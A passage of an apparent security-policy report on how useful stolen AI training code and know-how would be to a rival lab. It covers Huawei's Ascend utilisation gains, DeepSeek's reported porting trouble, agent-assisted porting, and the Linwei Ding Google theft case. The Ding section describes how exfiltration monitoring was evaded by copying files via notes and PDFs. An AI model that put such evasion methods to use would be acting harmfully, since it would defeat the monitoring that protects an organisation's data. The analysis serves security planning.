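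Even the number of chips affects how well a plan works. Each batch passes forward through the pipeline stages and then back to the first, so the last stage is idle at the start and end of each batch. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the share of time lost is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). If each chip holds v separate blocks of layers instead of one, the share falls to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1).

Huawei used two blocks per chip and reports that this cut the idle share from 18.98% to 10.49%. Those figures match the formulas for 16 stages and 64 pieces, which give 15/79 and 15/143. If a rival ran the same plan with the same batch on twice as many chips, each pipeline would get only 32 pieces, and the idle share would return to 15/79, or 19%.

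Some of these choices are settings that an engineer can change in minutes, but finding good values takes longer. Huawei simulated about 10,000 model configurations, using a simulator that came within about 11% of the measured time in two tests. The company then made its model wider than DeepSeek-V3 (7,680 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 7,168) because Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to their memory and network speed.

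### Huawei's rise from 18.9% to 30.0%

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE with existing software, combining Megatron, an open framework from NVIDIA, with MindSpeed, its own training platform for Ascend chips. The baseline system reached 18.9% utilisation and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. After further engineering, the system reached 30.0% utilisation and 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 chips.

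The Pangu Team reports the relative gain after each group of changes, which the table converts into utilisation.

| Change, in the order added | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% |
| Save memory by recomputing or moving out only selected results | 21.9% |
| Send messages between chips during calculations | 24.3% |
| Reduce delays from the ordinary processors that issue work to the chips | 28.2% |
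| Merge common operations into single kernels | 30.0% |

The largest gain came from the ordinary processors. Engineers tied processes to particular cores and removed points where the chips had to wait for each other. A thief reading stolen model code might not think to look for such problems, because they come from the machines rather than the model.

Going from 18.9% to 30.0% cuts the chip time needed for the same amount of training by 37%. Huawei was better placed to achieve this than most labs would be, because it makes the chips, could ask the people who wrote their software, and had a commercial reason to show the chips at their best.

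These percentages are a poor way to rank chips. By the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token, Huawei's run did about 57 trillion useful operations per second on each chip. Beam's utilisation on a B300 was lower, at 21%, but that works out at about 470 trillion useful operations per second.

### DeepSeek's reported failure on Ascend

DeepSeek had much less success, according to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times. Officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model in January. It had persistent technical problems training the successor, R2, on them, so it went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025)). Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run (The Decoder's *Deepseek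 reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*).

A summary of the same article in SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips* gives unstable chips, slower links between them and weaker software as the main reason that R2 missed a planned launch in May. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also reports a hardware gap, putting the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200 at almost twice that of the Ascend 910C.

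All three accounts of the failure rely on one newspaper story with anonymous sources. None of them gives utilisation figures or establishes that the failed run was pretraining. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and R2 may have used the same approach. In that case, some of the trouble could have come from mismatches between the training and inference software, a problem that Miles also has to manage. The episode is fair evidence that a skilled lab could lose months on new chips in 2025, even with the manufacturer's help, but weaker evidence about pretraining code in particular or about Ascend's software today.

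### Smaller ports and coding agents

More recent ports to Ascend went better. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image understanding and generation model trained entirely on Ascend chips. An extra import at the start of each program redirects calls meant for NVIDIA's CUDA software to Huawei's software, so the developers could leave those calls unchanged in the model's files. They still had to rebuild the mixture-of-experts calculation, because the GPU version used a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programming. They also had to reduce memory use, which was the tightest limit on training.

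One part of the work became simpler on Ascend because Huawei supplies a kernel that can use all the experts' weights in the layout that training produces. The GPU version has to split the weights first and keep a second copy.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports an even smaller port, in which researchers moved a method for training models to reason more briefly onto eight Ascend chips. They mainly switched off an unsupported compiler, stopped dividing matrices between chips, and adjusted how the model receives its inputs during inference. The trained model remained about as accurate as the original on a standard set of mathematics problems, which these changes did not affect.

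Coding agents can now do much of this porting. *TrainBridge* (2026) used agents to move five GPU training programs to Ascend 910C chips and speed up the code. The ported version of a language-model program had to bring its prediction error below 3.28 at the same training step as the original. An agent can check this condition itself, so it can keep revising the code until the code passes.

Agents can also write training software from scratch. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training engines that AI built for NVIDIA's H100 and for Ascend. The researchers recalculated how much arithmetic each model needed instead of relying on the engines' own figures. This was a sensible check, since an error in those figures would make an engine look faster than it is.

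These experiments were small. *TrainBridge* used between one and eight devices, and the models in *ForgeTrain*'s Ascend tests had 130 million and one billion parameters. At that scale, there is little or no network between machines to tune, and chips rarely fail. On thousands of chips, failures are routine, and testing a change to the plan can tie up the whole cluster. Agents have clearly made it easier to get a first working version. They probably help with large-scale tuning too, but these experiments were too small to show how much.

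### Why inference moves first

When a chip maker announces support for a new model within days of its release, the support is usually for inference rather than training. Inference runs only the forward pass, so it doesn't store gradients or optimizer state. It also needs far fewer chips working in sync, and a failure interrupts some users' requests instead of stopping a training run across the cluster.

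DeepSeek splits its model across GPUs differently for training and inference, even on the same kind of chip. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses groups of 32 H800s to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate replies. In the larger groups, each GPU holds two of a layer's routed experts, compared with four during training. A lab that has ported a model for inference therefore still has to do most of the work of porting its training.

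Inference ports also have gaps. The Ascend version of vLLM, a popular inference engine, is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features. A rival using Ascend chips for reinforcement learning would have to deal with the missing features when generating rollouts. It would have to do the same with its own environments, so the gaps do little to protect a stolen suite.

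### Similar clusters and free substitutes

The case against portability is much weaker if the rival has similar NVIDIA chips. The H800 and H100 share an architecture, so kernels written for one should run on the other. Zhao and colleagues also report that NVIDIA's communication library could use its existing optimisations on DeepSeek's unusual network.

DeepSeek's plan might not be the best one for H100s. Links inside an H800 machine are four times as fast as its network connections. With the H100's faster links and the same network, the ratio would be nine to one, and tensor parallelism might become worthwhile. But the rival could start with the stolen plan, use the prediction error to check the port, and tune the plan later. Pretraining code may well be easier to move between two such clusters than a large suite of environments.

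Stolen pretraining code is also less valuable because a rival may not need it. Megatron is free, and Huawei used it to train a 718-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek has published its FP8 matrix kernels and its library for moving tokens between experts, two of the parts of its code most closely fitted to its hardware.

Stolen pretraining code is worth less to a rival if it is hard to port or if the rival has little need for it. The rival can overcome poor portability by buying or renting the same chips, but its need for the code stays low whatever chips it has. Low need is less reassuring for environments, because public environments are a less complete substitute than public pretraining code is. Xiaomi's release, for instance, contained only a small part of the company's full suite.

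A free framework still lacks the owner's tuning. If a training run cost $100 million at Huawei's baseline utilisation, the same run would cost about $63 million at 30.0% utilisation. A thief with the same chips as the owner could save a comparable amount by taking well-tuned code, so free frameworks reduce the need to steal code but don't eliminate it.

Some of what a lab learns during pretraining applies to any chip. Huawei tested a common shortcut that skips tokens when an expert has too many to process. In a 20-billion-parameter model, this raised the prediction error by about 0.008 with 64 experts and 0.017 with 256. The larger model would have skipped about 8% of its tokens, compared with 6% in the smaller one, so Huawei decided against the shortcut. A thief who found this result in a lab's notes could use it immediately without paying for the experiments. Huawei published its result,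 but other labs keep many of theirs secret.

### Linwei Ding and Google's infrastructure files

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is a well-documented case of stolen know-how closely tied to one company's systems. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023.

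The files covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the software that runs them. They also covered Google's GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A rival without TPUs couldn't run software written for them. But the indictment describes much of the material as specifications and design documents, which could help someone build a similar system without running Google's code.

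Ding seems to have had this in mind. He founded Zhisuan, a company in China, to develop software for managing AI clusters. A document he circulated there mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google buys its GPUs from another company, so its methods for connecting them might have been easier for a start-up to use than its TPU designs.

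At Ding's trial, prosecutors said their expert witnesses had testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years. The defence replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). It had earlier compared them to a single piece of a puzzle, of little value without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)).

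Design documents could save a company years if it can afford to build a supercomputer, but may help very little otherwise. The public accounts of the case don't describe any system built from the files, so they can't show how much time a capable rival would have saved.

On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The judge upheld the theft convictions, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal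 After IP Theft Trial*).

On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

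Google monitored transfers out of its network, but Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. At a hearing in June, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). An insider could take an environment's task instructions, rubrics and reward code in the same way, since they are also mostly text. The container images are much larger and would be harder to hide.
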